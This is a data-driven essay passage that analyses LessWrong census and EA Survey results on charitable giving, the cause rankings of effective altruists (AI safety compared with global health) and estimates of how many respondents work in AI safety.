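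A comparison of medians ignores age and income, so Branwen also ran regressions, which estimate how much each factor matters while holding the others fixed. Donations and incomes are so uneven that a few huge values would dominate the result, and Branwen therefore replaced each amount with its natural logarithm. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so Branwen added $1 to every amount before the conversion. The simplest of the regressions gave this equation:

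log(donation + 1) = −2.06 + 1.27 × (identifies as an effective altruist) + 0.04 × (takes part in the community) + 0.094 × age + 0.32 × log(income + 1)

The first two variables are 1 for yes and 0 for no. Because the equation uses logarithms, the 1.27 added for identifying as an effective altruist multiplies the predicted donation by e^1.27, or about 3.5 (Branwen rounded it to 3). The equation predicts a donation of about $73 for a 30-year-old who earns $60,000 and is not an effective altruist, and about $260 for one who is. Each extra year of age adds about 10%, and doubling income adds about 25%. Taking part in the community made no detectable difference once the equation included identification as an effective altruist.

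Age and income therefore mattered as Alexander had predicted, and effective altruists still gave more after accounting for both. The same equation may help explain why the median donation is higher in recent censuses. The median respondent in 2024 was about six years older than in 2013–2014 and earned about twice as much. By Branwen's estimates, those two changes would raise a $50 donation to about $110, which is close to the median of $100 in 2022 and 2023 but well below the $300 in 2024.

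### How far can the result be trusted?

The regression includes only 347 people. It drops anyone with a missing answer, which excludes every 2013 respondent, because that year's census didn't ask about taking part in the community. It also excludes about half of the 2014 newcomers, mostly because they skipped the questions about money. The keener returning respondents of 2014 are not in the sample either. With so few people, the estimate is imprecise, and the real multiple could plausibly be anywhere from 1.7 to 7.4.

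Branwen's more elaborate models kept all 2,253 people by using whatever answers each person had given. They treated answers to the two questions about effective altruism as signs of a single underlying commitment, and one model also adjusted for education and type of job. These models estimated that effective altruists gave about 6 times as much as other respondents, with a range from less than 2 to about 20 times. Effective altruists gave more in all of Branwen's models, but how much more is uncertain.

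Adding $1 to each donation caused a long argument in *LW survey*, the LessWrong discussion of the analysis. More than a quarter of respondents gave nothing, and on the resulting log scale the step from $0 to $100 is as large as the step from $100 to $10,000. The result therefore depends heavily on whether people give anything at all, and less on how much donors give. Branwen did not believe that the constant could matter and asked the critics to use the published code. One commenter reported doing so with the more elaborate model. Adding $100 instead of $1 cut the coefficient for effective altruism from about 1.8 to 1.0, and adding $1,000 cut it to 0.5. These coefficients mean that the donation plus the added amount is roughly 6, 2.7 and 1.6 times as large for effective altruists. The difference remained statistically significant every time and even became more so, so the arbitrary choice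 of constant affected the size of the effect but not its direction.

Another commenter avoided the problem by plotting the donations without a regression, splitting people into four age groups (under 20, 20 to 30, 30 to 40, and 40 to 70). In every age group, effective altruists were more likely than others to have given something, and their donations were generally larger. The median donation was above $0 for both effective altruists and others in every age group. This is probably the best answer to su3su2u1, since anyone can check it by looking at the plots.

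It only partly answers Branwen's doubt about the long run. The data included hardly any older effective altruists. If effective altruism leads a 20-year-old to give $60 instead of $20, but they would have given $50,000 at the age of 50 anyway, the movement has achieved very little. Only a study that followed people for decades could rule that out.

Self-reporting might distort the gap in either direction. Commenters noticed that effective altruists often reported exact donation amounts, while other people's figures clustered at round numbers. Effective altruists may have looked up their records while others guessed. If so, the real gap would be larger than the reported one, because people who guess at their own generosity tend to guess high. But effective altruists also have more reason to be embarrassed by a small figure and might exaggerate it.

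The most serious problem is that giving may lead people to adopt the label, as well as the reverse. One respondent to the 2014 census agreed with effective altruism but was unsure whether to say they identified with it. While taking the survey, they were reminded that they had given nothing to charity that year, and decided that they probably should not. Anyone who reasons this way moves a zero from the effective altruists' figures to everyone else's. The regression cannot correct for this because it compares people at one point in time, without data on what they gave before they heard of the movement.

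The commenters also disagreed about what would count as hypocrisy. Branwen argued that the total given matters most because effective altruists care about the total amount of good done. A critic objected that by this measure, a hundred effective altruists would be less hypocritical if one gave $1 million and the rest gave nothing than if each gave $100. Others thought the share of people who give nothing, or the share of income given, was a fairer test of whether members live by their beliefs. A question about donations also misses effective altruists who contribute through their jobs or are students preparing for such jobs.

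### Has anyone repeated the test?

Nobody appears to have repeated Branwen's regression on a later LessWrong census. The published results for 2022, 2023 and 2024 seem to include donation figures only for the whole sample.

The 2024 data would allow a rough comparison between effective altruists and other respondents. If both groups were equally willing to state an amount, about 42 of the 160 donation figures come from people who said yes to effective altruism. If the amounts varied as much as in 2014, a sample of that size would have about a three-in-four chance of detecting a 3.5-fold gap, but it would give only a very imprecise estimate of the gap's size.

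Alexander's surveys have far more respondents. A reader of Rethink Charity's report wondered how effective altruists' giving compares with that of other people with the same income, and someone referred them to the Slate Star Codex survey data and some code for analysing it. Those data would allow a comparison only between effective altruists and other readers of the blog, but that is also the comparison required to test Branwen's result.

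### Donations in the EA Survey

The EA Survey is a better source on what effective altruists give, but it has no comparison group. It last included a question about donation amounts in 2020, and later rounds omitted the question because space was short and people consider money a sensitive subject.

Rethink Priorities' *Donation*, the analysis of that round, reports that the median respondent gave $528 in 2019 and the mean was $7,516. The median share of income donated was 2.96%. Of those who answered, 80% had given something, and between a fifth and a quarter had given at least a tenth of their income, depending on how people with missing or tiny incomes are treated. *Donation* reports no strong trend in either the median or the mean over the years of the survey.

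Non-response is a problem here too, since 31% of the 2,056 respondents did not answer the question. The survey also misses many effective altruists. Earlier estimates suggested that only about 40% of even the most engaged fill it in. Respondents reported giving $10.7 million in total, which the analysts thought was probably less than a quarter of what the movement's individual donors gave, excluding the super-rich.

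In 2019, the top 1.3% of donors gave 60% of the money. Rethink Charity's report has a full breakdown for 2018.

| Amount given in 2018 | Share of donors | Share of all money |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 or less | 55.2% | 1.4% |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | 34.2% | 14% |
| $10,000 to $100,000 | 9.4% | 27.8% |
| More than $100,000 | 1.3% | 57% |

In the EA Survey, giving $1,000 put someone in the top half of donors, but reaching the top tenth took more than $11,000. Giving was similarly uneven in the LessWrong census, where a tenth of respondents gave at least two-thirds of the money in 2024. The total in each survey depends on a handful of people and could change greatly if two or three of them didn't take part. The EA Survey total fell from $16.1 million for 2018 to $10.7 million for 2019, when fewer people took part.

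Effective altruists in the EA Survey gave more than those in the LessWrong census. They gave a median of $450 for 2013 and about $330 for 2014, compared with $100 for the effective altruists in Branwen's pooled data. This is unsurprising, since someone who ticks "yes" in a questionnaire for LessWrong readers may have no other connection to effective altruism.

The gap between effective altruists and the general public is also wider than the medians suggest. Across all years of the EA Survey, American respondents who were not students gave an average of 7.9% of their income, about four times the usual American share. Part of the gap comes from the largest donors, and part may come from who chooses to answer the survey.

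### Do low donations come from students and newcomers?

In the 2019 EA Survey, 146 people who had given nothing explained why, and their most common reasons were the ones that Alexander and the club organiser had offered in defence. About 39% were students, 20% said their income was too low, 10% planned to give later and 8% contributed in other ways, such as by working for an effective altruist organisation.

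Even without students, the typical donation is well below a tenth of income. Among full-time workers who were not students and earned more than $10,000, the median donation for 2018 was $2,000, about three times the median for all respondents. The median share of income donated was 3.4%, compared with 3.2% for all respondents. In 2019 the share for the same group was 2.9%, slightly below the overall median. Effective altruists with jobs give more dollars because they earn more, but most do not give a noticeably larger share of their income. Roughly a quarter of them gave 10% or more.

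Recent arrivals also pull the median down. *The 2015 Survey of Effective Altruists*, by .impact, reported a median of $330 for 2014, which several readers found alarmingly low. One of them pointed out that 37% of respondents had not become involved until 2015, and another 24% had first become involved during 2014. The survey team then calculated a median of $1,500 for the 467 people who had been involved since 2013 or earlier. The team cautioned that if people who lose interest drop out of the movement, those who remain after a few years will be unusually committed, so their generosity does not show that newcomers will become equally generous. The same caution applies to all such comparisons.

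Donations are surprisingly low even among people who are earning to give, that is, choosing a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income. In *ea donations* (2016), a blog post reanalysing the 2015 survey, the 236 non-students on this path, including some who had not started yet, had a median donation of about $783 for 2014. In the 2020 round, the median person who reported earning to give donated $2,000, or 4.6% of their income, and only about 30% gave a tenth or more. Among those who had joined the movement between 2009 and 2014, the medians were about $20,000 and 20% of income. Alexander's plan to start small and give much more once he was well paid matches what these long-standing members report, but the figures leave out anyone who had the same plan and then left the movement.

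## Which causes do respondents rank highest and give to?

Effective altruists now rate AI safety about as highly as global health, but in the years with donation data, they gave far more to global health. The ratings come from the EA Survey, because the LessWrong censuses seem never to have asked respondents to rank causes. The 2012 to 2016 censuses did ask about donations to particular charities, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

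### Gifts to MIRI, 2012 to 2014

Three censuses asked how much people had given to charity over the past year and how much of it had gone to MIRI or the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). Because the question combined the two groups and CFAR runs workshops on reasoning, the answers don't strictly measure giving to AI safety. The 2013 and 2014 censuses also asked about gifts to other charities that work on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation.

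| Census | Mean given to charity | Mean given to MIRI and CFAR | Total for MIRI and CFAR | Mean given to other existential-risk charities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | $444 | $309 | about $297,000 | no figure |
| 2013 | $1,181 | $307 | about $366,000 | $6 |
| 2014 | $1,997 | $512 | about $517,000 | $63 |

In 2013 and 2014, MIRI and CFAR received about a quarter of the money respondents gave. The 2012 means imply a share of 70%, which is almost certainly wrong. The spread of the answers implies that somebody reported giving at least $50,000 to the two groups, but nobody reported giving more than about $36,000 in total. At least one large donor must have skipped the question about total giving or left this gift out of the answer.

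In each of the three years, at least three-quarters of those who answered had given nothing to MIRI or CFAR. In 2014, one person must have given $60,000 or more. Most of the money came from effective altruists. In 2013 they gave the two groups an average of $800 per person, about a third of all their giving, while other respondents gave an average of $53, about a tenth of theirs.

Many more people agreed with MIRI than gave to it. On a scale of 1 to 5, respondents to the 2014 census rated MIRI's mission 3.9 on average and its effectiveness 3.2. Some presumably didn't give because they thought the problem was important but doubted that MIRI would solve it. Gifts to MIRI are therefore a poor measure of how many people cared about AI safety, especially since donors then had few other AI safety groups to choose from.

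### The 2016 totals

The 2016 diaspora survey listed charities by name, and *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* reports the total donated to each. Dividing each total by the mean gift gives the number of donors.

| Recipient (2016) | Total | Donors | Median gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against Malaria Foundation | $483,935 | 254 | $300 |
| GiveDirectly | $154,410 | 108 | $450 |
| Schistosomiasis Control Initiative | $47,908 | 57 | $200 |
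| Deworm the World Initiative | $28,820 | 51 | $150 |
| MIRI | $141,793 | 100 | $100 |
| CFAR | $127,101 | 40 | $150 |
| Other existential-risk charities | $169,301 | 85 | $200 |
| Animal rights charities | $83,130 | 76 | $154 |
| Charities combating global warming | $13,012 | 53 | $100 |
| Charities combating nuclear risk | $491 | 6 | $75 |
| Charities not on the list | $564,890 | 340 | $200 |

The first four charities work on global health and poverty by handing out bed nets, giving cash to poor households and treating children for parasitic worms. Together they received $715,073, or 30% of the $2.39 million that respondents reported giving. MIRI received 6%.

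The true figure for AI safety must be higher than MIRI's, because some of the "other existential-risk charities" will have worked on AI. Counting every dollar given to those charities, MIRI and CFAR as AI safety money gives an upper limit of about $438,000, or 18% of all giving. That is still well short of the global health total. (The question about other existential-risk charities was separate from the list, so some of those gifts probably also appear under charities not on the list.)

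Effective altruists' donations in 2013 reflected GiveWell's influence. Hurford and colleagues found that GiveWell's three recommended charities that year, the Against Malaria Foundation, the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative and GiveDirectly, received the most from effective altruists, with MIRI fourth. In the 2016 census, 666 of 1,696 people said effective altruism had caused them to make donations they would not otherwise have made.

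MIRI and CFAR's combined share of all giving fell from about a quarter in 2014 to 11% in 2016, and the dollar amount roughly halved. The drop may reflect little about the community's priorities, because the diaspora survey reached a different group and the absence of two or three large donors could explain much of it. One person must have given CFAR about $55,000 or more in 2016, over two-fifths of its total.

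### The most feared catastrophe is not the top cause

Census respondents also picked the disaster they thought most likely to wipe out more than 90% of humanity before 2100. In 2016, 22.5% of those who answered chose an engineered pandemic, 20.6% nuclear war, 17.2% "unfriendly AI" and 16.0% environmental collapse. AI's share was about 15% in 2012.

These answers rank disasters by likelihood, with AI third, so they don't show which causes respondents would prioritize. To choose a cause, a donor also has to consider how much an extra dollar would achieve and whether others already fund it. Global poverty and animal welfare could not appear among the answers because neither would kill 90% of humanity. Most respondents did not expect any such disaster, and the median respondent in 2016 thought humanity had an 80% chance of reaching 2100 without one.

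A commenter on the 2012 results pointed out that the question does not quite measure existential risk either. Humanity might recover from a plague that killed 95% of people, while a disaster that killed only 5% could permanently limit its future. Someone who cares mainly about the long term might therefore give an answer other than the disaster they fear most.

The 2016 donations did not always match the catastrophes respondents thought most likely. Nuclear war was the choice of 326 people, but only six gave to charities that combat it, for a total of $491. Fewer people chose AI, yet MIRI alone received almost 300 times that amount.

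### How effective altruists ranked causes in 2024

In the 2024 EA Survey, respondents rated each cause on a five-step scale according to how much of effective altruism's resources it should get: none, some, significant resources, near-top priority or top priority. About 1,850 people answered. The figures below come from Pedersen and Moss (2025), in *EA Survey 2024*, and from a short summary by Ballan, in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*

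| Cause (2024) | Top priority | Top or near-top priority |
|---|---|---|
| AI risks | 35% | about 70% |
| Global health and poverty | 30% | about 70% |
| Animal welfare | 21% | about 55% |
| Biosecurity | 15% | 62% |
| Mental health | 5% | 19% |

AI risks and global health had the highest average ratings, both just below "near-top priority". Biosecurity came next, slightly ahead of animal welfare, which had more keen supporters but a lower average because more people also rated it low. Climate change, which is not in the table, divided people more than mental health did, with 35% rating it a top or near-top priority and 38% wanting it to get some resources or none.

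People rated the causes one at a time, so they could give the top rating to more than one. Some evidently did, since the top-priority shares in the table add up to 106%. So the 35% for AI is not the share who would choose AI safety if they could fund only one cause.

Another question asked people to divide the movement's resources among broad areas. On average they gave 36.6% to near-term causes that help humans, 35.0% to longtermist causes, 24.3% to near-term causes that help animals and 10.0% to anything else. These averages also add up to about 106%, probably because some people left boxes empty, so they are only approximate.

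The longtermist category included all global catastrophic risks. One reader asked why AI belonged there when many people expect it to become dangerous within ten years, but Moss's team had not assigned AI to any category. People who rated AI highly as a cause gave almost twice as much to the longtermist category as other people did and tended to agree that effects on the very long-term future matter most, so most of them seem to think of AI as a longtermist cause.

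A supplementary survey in 2023 listed AI separately. Jamie E and Moss (2024), in *EA Survey*, report an average split of 29.7% for global health and development, 23.2% for AI risks, 18.7% for farm animals, 16.0% for other existential risks, 5.1% for wild animals and 7.3% for other causes. Global health leads AI by 6.5 points, but AI and the other existential risks together get 39.2%, so which cause comes first depends partly on how finely a questionnaire divides them.

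### When did AI risk catch up?

Poverty was the most popular cause in the 2014 survey, followed by metacharity (work that supports other charities or the movement itself) and rationality. Poverty was still clearly ahead in 2015. Ratings of most causes rose over the next five years. *EA Survey 2019 Series* mentions the philosopher Peter Singer's warning that making existential risk the public face of effective altruism could endanger a broad-based movement. In *EA Survey 2020*, global poverty still had the highest rating, but its support had fallen over time while support for AI risk and animal welfare had grown.

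By 2022 global poverty ranked first, marginally ahead of AI risk, and Jamie E and Moss reported biosecurity close behind. In 2024 more respondents rated AI risk a top priority than global health, by 35% to 30%. That gap is larger than chance would usually produce, but the two causes had the same average rating, so AI risk has caught up with global health without clearly passing it. There seems to have been no survey in 2025.

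AI risk and animal welfare are the only causes whose ratings rose between 2022 and 2024. Ratings for climate change and mental health fell to their lowest level since the survey began asking about them. Pedersen and Moss suggest that ratings for most causes peaked in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic, the war in Ukraine and the money then flowing into effective altruism. The war is a doubtful explanation, because Russia's full-scale invasion came more than a year after the 2020 survey. Money is more plausible, because members can rate every cause highly when they expect the movement's funds to keep growing, but have to choose between causes once a major donor like FTX collapses.

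### Do rationalists rank AI higher than other effective altruists?

LessWrong readers probably rate causes differently from other EA Survey respondents, but recent reports don't measure this. The 2024 analysis compared ratings by age, gender, ethnicity, student status, year of joining and engagement, but not by use of LessWrong. It is unclear when the EA Survey last published cause rankings for LessWrong readers separately.

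The 2014 survey recorded which link each respondent had followed, and people who came from different sites differed in many ways, often by 10 to 20 percentage points. LessWrong readers were probably overrepresented, and one critic thought this could be by anything from about 5% to a factor of three. This would inflate support for AI safety in the overall results. The critic acknowledged that it would distort comparisons between LessWrong readers and everyone else less. However, the groups were too small for reliable figures on existential risk.

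Poverty came first in 2014 despite this bias, so its lead in the whole movement was probably larger. The same readers may also partly explain why rationality came third.

Effective altruists in the 2013 LessWrong census gave about a third of their donations to MIRI and CFAR. In the 2020 EA Survey, long-term and AI charities received about 13% of the money that respondents assigned to the four main types of charity. The comparison is rough because the years and categories differ and the census figure depends on a few large donors. Still, a gap that wide is consistent with rationalists favouring AI safety more than other effective altruists do.

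In the 2024 survey, people who rated AI highly as a cause were more willing to back long shots with large payoffs and less likely to think that the movement should defer to mainstream experts. Both attitudes are common on LessWrong.

### The dispute between AE Studio and Rethink Priorities

In spring 2024, AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, surveyed alignment researchers and effective altruists separately. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (Berg, 2024) reports the answers of about 375 people. About 250 of them were effective altruists who spent more than five hours a week on a particular cause, and as a group they worked on more than ten causes.

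These active effective altruists considered global health and animal welfare more promising than AI risk. About 30% had a positive view of the movement's shift towards longtermist causes, and 35% did not. Only about 25% thought longtermist causes should be the movement's primary focus, while 45% disagreed. Participants had predicted that the community would be much more enthusiastic. AE Studio concluded that effective altruists were lukewarm about longtermism.

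Rethink Priorities, whose samples were much larger, replied that this was overstated. In its data, AI risk was almost level with global poverty and well ahead of animal welfare. It also saw a division, rather than the indifference AE Studio described, between highly engaged effective altruists, who favoured longtermist causes, and less engaged ones, who favoured near-term causes. Moss and Schmiess had found the same pattern in 2020.

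AE Studio's first explanation for the gap was that the EA Survey included many people with only a loose connection to the movement. That would make sense if the most active people cared less about AI, but Rethink Priorities had found that they cared more. Over 500 respondents worked for effective altruist organisations and over 800 did direct work (working on a cause instead of funding it), and both groups ranked AI risk and biosecurity highest.

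How AE Studio recruited participants may still have affected the results. A sample that covers more than ten causes can easily include too few people from the largest ones. AE Studio also had a separate questionnaire for alignment researchers, so some effective altruists who worked on AI may have answered that one instead. Neither side tested this, but it could explain why such an active group was so unenthusiastic about AI.

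Differences in wording are better documented. AE Studio asked how promising each cause was, while Rethink Priorities asked how much of the movement's resources it should get. "Promising" can suggest something new with room to grow, so a person could reasonably call a small cause promising even if it should never get the most money. AE Studio added that its participants could call every cause promising, whereas people have to choose when asked about resources. But Rethink Priorities' scale also let people call several causes a top priority, which weakens this second point.

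The questions about longtermism differed even more. Rethink Priorities asked an ethical question, whether the very long-term future is the most important consideration in doing good, while AE Studio asked about a change in the movement. Someone can accept longtermism and still regret that it has crowded out other work, or think the community should decide its own direction.

AE Studio also pointed to a recent Rethink Priorities survey about dissatisfaction with effective altruism. Among the dissatisfied, 22% mentioned the movement's choice of causes and 16% mentioned too much focus on AI, existential risk or longtermism. Rethink Priorities agreed that a significant minority thought the shift toward these areas had gone too far. But it did not accept that the responses showed which causes people preferred, because only 38 people had complained about priorities without mentioning AI or existential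 risk. Of those, eight mentioned animals and four mentioned global poverty.

By the end of the exchange, AE Studio was considering changing its headline and said that Rethink Priorities' rankings should carry more weight in decisions about specific causes. It stood by its finding that active effective altruists disagreed about the shift.

The 2024 EA Survey later gave each side some support. The average answer to the statement about the long-term future was neutral, but the answers formed two clusters, one agreeing and one disagreeing. Highly engaged respondents would give 38.9% of resources to longtermist causes, compared with 29.7% among the less engaged, as Rethink Priorities would have predicted. But the highly engaged would also give 29.6% to near-term human causes and 26.1% to animals, more than half in total, so they could easily object to making longtermism the movement's main focus.

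### Do people who rank AI safety first also give to it?

Respondents to the 2020 EA Survey rated global poverty highest, with AI risk not far behind. The gap was much wider in donations, which Rethink Priorities counted for 2019.

| Type of charity | Share of donors who gave to it | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Global poverty | 62% | $1,703,870 |
| Animal welfare | 27.3% | $645,086 |
| Long-term future and AI | 18.2% | $418,403 |
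| The effective altruism movement itself | 17.2% | $330,910 |

Poverty charities received four times as much as long-term and AI charities, mainly because they had more donors. Of the roughly 430 people who said where they had given, about 270 supported poverty charities and 80 supported long-term and AI charities. The average gift was about $6,400 in the first group and $5,300 in the second.

The figures probably understate giving to AI safety. The long-term category included only two named recipients, MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund, while global poverty had six. Gifts to any other AI safety group were counted under "other". An earlier EA Survey had the same problem. The far future received the least money of any cause in 2015 and 2016, but the questionnaire listed only two organisations working on it. The figures are also incomplete, since only 20.9% of respondents named any recipient,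 and the four totals cover less than a third of all the money respondents gave.

Many people who put AI first may be working on it instead of donating. People in direct work rate AI highly, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because they might also donate and some may have come to rate AI highly because of their jobs. Effective altruists who favour AI safety may also believe that it needs skilled people more than it needs small donations, so they could rank it first and still give little to it.

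Settling this would require comparing each respondent's top-rated cause with their donations and job. The 2020 survey asked about all three, but no published table seems to combine them. Later rounds have no donation figures, so we don't know whether the rise in AI's rating by 2024 led individual donors to give more to it.

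## How many respondents work in AI safety or plan to?

About one in nine respondents to the December 2024 LessWrong census probably worked in AI safety. This estimate is based on indirect answers, and the true share could plausibly be from 3% to 22%. No LessWrong census or ACX survey appears to have published answers to a direct question about working in AI safety or planning to.

The 2025 census is unlikely to include a new question about AI safety jobs, because Screwtape was cutting questions to shorten the form. In the comments on *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025), the post that opened the census, a reader asked why it had no questions about how people use language models. Screwtape had dropped them after someone with more survey experience advised that 70 questions was about the upper limit, and the form was still too long.

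*ACX Survey Results 2025* covers Long COVID, office architecture and the right punishment for shoplifters, but not AI safety work. The post presents the answers Alexander found most interesting, so the questionnaire may still have included the topic. No title in LessWrong's index of surveys mentions careers in AI safety, though the index includes a survey on careers in cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later). Several surveys from 2022 covered alignment researchers' tools and reading, but they can't show what share of rationalists work in the field because their respondents already did.

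### People whose field is AI

Recent censuses asked people about their field of work or study and their type of employer or occupation. Two of the answers relate to AI safety.

| Census | Field is "Computers (AI)" | Share | Works for a non-profit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 32 of 178 | 18.0% | 22 of 183 | 12.0% |
| 2023 | 82 of 526 | 15.6% | 36 of 548 | 6.6% |
| 2024 | 41 of 267 | 15.4% | 27 of 275 | 9.8% |

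The share of respondents in AI was lower in 2024 than in *2022 Survey Results*, but the margin of error on that difference is about seven percentage points, so the series shows no clear trend.

"Computers (AI)" is a loose measure of AI safety work because it includes machine learning students and engineers who don't work on safety, and leaves out lawyers who work on AI regulation. Students were 19% of respondents in 2024. If they were as common in AI as in other fields, about eight of the 41 people in this category were students, though a doctoral student may well be doing safety research.

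Respondents could choose only one field, so the category misses other safety workers besides lawyers. A mathematician who studies idealised agents would probably have chosen mathematics, as 16 people did in 2024, and the office manager of an alignment group might have chosen business or "other". A programmer at such a group could reasonably have chosen practical computing, the most common answer, with 98 people.

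Screwtape has kept the categories from earlier years and remarked in the 2024 results that AI work had probably already become practical computer work. Two programmers who both build on language models all day could now choose different categories. The number of people who work with AI could therefore rise while the AI category's share stays flat.

The non-profit figures are a useful check because many AI safety groups are non-profits. But they also include people who work for hospitals or food banks, and they leave out safety teams at companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Independent researchers who live on grants may call themselves self-employed, a separate category that 27 people chose in 2024.

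In the 2024 survey, 34 of 268 respondents (12.7%) said they had got a job or found an employee through the LessWrong community at least once, and another 17 thought the community might have been one of several factors. These jobs could have been in any industry and at any time since the site opened, and some of the 34 were the employers.

### Members of the AI alignment community

In 2023, Screwtape asked respondents to name any neighbouring communities missing from the list, and many wrote in AI safety. This surprised Screwtape, who thought of AI safety as a field of work but reasoned that such a small field might well resemble a community. The 2024 list included "AI Alignment". Of the 260 people who answered, 62 (23.8%) said they were members, 75 (28.8%) said "sorta" and 123 (47.3%) said no. By comparison, 69 people said they were members of the effective altruism community and 28 of the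 forecasting community.

A respondent could truthfully claim to be a member without working in AI safety, for example by reading alignment research in the evenings and arguing about it at meetups. Only 41 people gave AI as their field, so at least 21 of the 62 members must have named another field or skipped that question. Some of them were presumably amateurs, while others may have worked in AI safety as lawyers, mathematicians or managers. The published totals do not distinguish between the two groups.

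Some professionals may also have answered "sorta" or no, because someone who works on, say, export controls for AI chips might not call that work "alignment". But most AI safety professionals who read LessWrong would probably say yes, so 23.8% is a reasonable rough ceiling for the share of respondents employed in the field.

### The Hamming question

The 2024 census asked respondents to name the most important problem in their field and explain why they were not working on it, or to write "I am" if they were. Both questions are versions of ones the mathematician Richard Hamming used to ask colleagues at Bell Labs.

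About 45% wrote "I am", far more than Screwtape had expected. Everyone answered for their own field, so a biologist studying antibiotic resistance could truthfully write "I am", as could an alignment researcher. The 45% is therefore not the share who were working on AI alignment, though many people named it as the most important problem. Someone who named alignment but worked on making chatbots faster would be in the other 55%.

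To identify people who work on alignment, researchers would have to count those who named it in the first answer and wrote "I am" in the second. The published results do not combine the two answers or include the number of people who gave them. Researchers could count them in the public data file, at least among respondents who agreed to share their answers. That count would be the closest thing to a direct measure in any recent census, but it would miss people who work on AI safety and think another problem in their field matters more.

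The 45% may overstate even how many people work on their field's most important problem. People who don't had more reason to skip the question, because explaining why they have spent years on something less important takes longer and is less pleasant than typing "I am". People also tend to see their own problem as the important one, either because they chose it for that reason or because they have since persuaded themselves that it is.

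### An estimate for 2024

The field-of-work question is the most natural starting point, but an estimate based on it requires guessing how many of the 41 people in AI worked on safety and how many of the 226 people in other fields did. The table shows a low, middle and high guess for each.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety workers among the 41 in AI | 14 (a third) | 21 (half) | 31 (three-quarters) |
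| Safety workers among the 226 in other fields | 3 | 8 | 15 |
| Total | 17 | 29 | 46 |
| Share of the 267 who gave a field | 6.4% | 10.9% | 17.2% |
| Range with sampling error | 3% to 9% | 7% to 15% | 13% to 22% |

The fractions are judgements. A third would be far too high for the AI industry as a whole, but LessWrong has been warning its readers about AI since 2009, and readers who went into AI are much more likely than their colleagues to have chosen safety. Three-quarters would leave only ten people for all other AI work and study, which seems close to the lowest plausible number. The guesses for other fields are even less certain. The middle one is about one person in 28.

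The margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), the usual formula for a share in a random sample, where p is the share and n is the number of answers. For the middle guess, p is 0.109 and n is 267, so the margin is 3.7 percentage points. It would be almost the same if all 279 respondents had given their field. The choice of guesses matters more than the sample size, because going from the low to the high guess changes the estimate by nearly 11 points.

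The alignment membership figures provide a partly independent check. In the 2024 EA Survey, 42.4% of highly engaged effective altruists said their main approach to doing good was to work full-time on an impactful cause, compared with 11.7% of less engaged ones. If alignment community members resemble the first group and people who said "sorta" resemble the second, about 26 of the 62 members and 9 of the 75 who said "sorta" would work in the field. That is 35 people, or 13% of the 260 who answered.

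The analogy is imperfect. Effective altruists can choose among many causes and employers, while the alignment community has one subject and a limited number of jobs, so it may have more amateurs per professional. But many alignment researchers publish and discuss their work on LessWrong, which would raise the share. The two calculations rest on different assumptions yet differ by only about two points, which is mildly reassuring.

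Selection could bias both calculations in either direction. People in AI safety have professional reasons to visit LessWrong and may have seen the invitation more often, but they may be too busy for a long questionnaire. The share in AI safety is probably lower among all rationalists than among census respondents, because people with only a casual interest in the community are less likely both to take its surveys and to work in a field so closely connected to it. It is probably lower still among ACX readers, most of whom don't fully identify as rationalists.

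### Who plans to enter the field?

The three recent censuses contain no question about career plans. Some respondents who aren't working on alignment may have explained in the second Hamming answer that they are still studying for it, but Screwtape did not summarise those explanations. One also cannot count the students in AI as future safety workers, because most jobs open to them are in ordinary AI development.

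Surveys of people already interested in AI safety find that many want to work in the field. *Analysis of AI Safety Surveys for Field Building Insights* includes a survey connected with AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course on the risks of advanced AI that the organisers announced on LessWrong. The vast majority of respondents said they would look for a job, internship or fellowship after the course. But many people take the course because they want to enter the field, so this result is weak evidence about the typical LessWrong reader, who may not intend to change careers.

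Another part of that analysis compares what 89 people in industry and 31 academics said would help them. Those in industry were much more interested in jobs, internships and fellowships, and in credentials that would impress an employer. Academics more often wanted reading lists, overviews of the field and project ideas. One possible reason is that academics can start working on AI safety by changing their research topic, while software engineers usually have to change employers. If so, a question about "planning to get a job in AI safety" would miss some academics who intend to work on it in their current jobs.

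### Effective altruists in the 2024 EA Survey

The 2024 EA Survey was the first to ask people about their main approach to doing good, and 2,078 people took part overall.

| Main approach to doing good (2024) | Share |
|---|---|
| Working full-time on an impactful cause | 28.7% |
| Effective giving | 26.5% |
| Building skills to have an impact later | 26.0% |
| Working part-time on an impactful cause | 8.6% |
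| Not spending significant time or money on impact | 6.5% |
| Other | 3.7% |

Thirty-seven percent were working on a cause at least part-time, and another 26 percent were preparing to. The published figures do not divide either group by cause, so someone in the first group could be an alignment researcher or could run a charity that distributes bed nets.

The 35% of respondents who rated AI risks a top priority allow a very rough estimate. If that share were the same in every row, and everyone who gave AI the top rating also worked on it or trained for it, 13% of respondents would be working on AI risks and 9% building skills for it. The 13% may be too high, because people could give several causes the top rating but can work on only one. It may also be too low, because earlier EA Surveys found that people in direct work rate AI risk higher than others do. The true figure is unlikely to be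 above 37%, the share who said that working on any cause was their main approach, though a few AI safety employees may consider their donations more important than their jobs.

A separate question covered career strategy. Research was the most common answer, at 18.5%, and again it could be research on any subject. The share still deciding fell from 19.6% in 2022 to 14% in 2024. Undergraduates, who have the most open career plans, fell from 17.7% of respondents in 2020 to 9.4% in 2024. As the movement ages, a survey will find fewer people planning to enter AI safety and more who have already entered it or settled elsewhere, even if the field is as attractive as before.

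The share of respondents who work on AI safety is probably higher than the share among all people who call themselves effective altruists. The survey team suspects that less engaged effective altruists are less likely to take the survey, and these people are also far less likely to work full-time on a cause.

Rationalists appear to favor AI safety, which should raise the share of rationalist effective altruists who work on it. However, the EA Survey's published career figures do not separate LessWrong users from other respondents.

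### How many AI safety workers are rationalists or effective altruists?

As with effective altruism, the share of rationalists who work in AI safety says little by itself about the share of AI safety workers who are rationalists. The relation between the two shares is:

share of AI safety workers who are rationalists = share of rationalists who work in AI safety × (number of rationalists ÷ number of AI safety workers)

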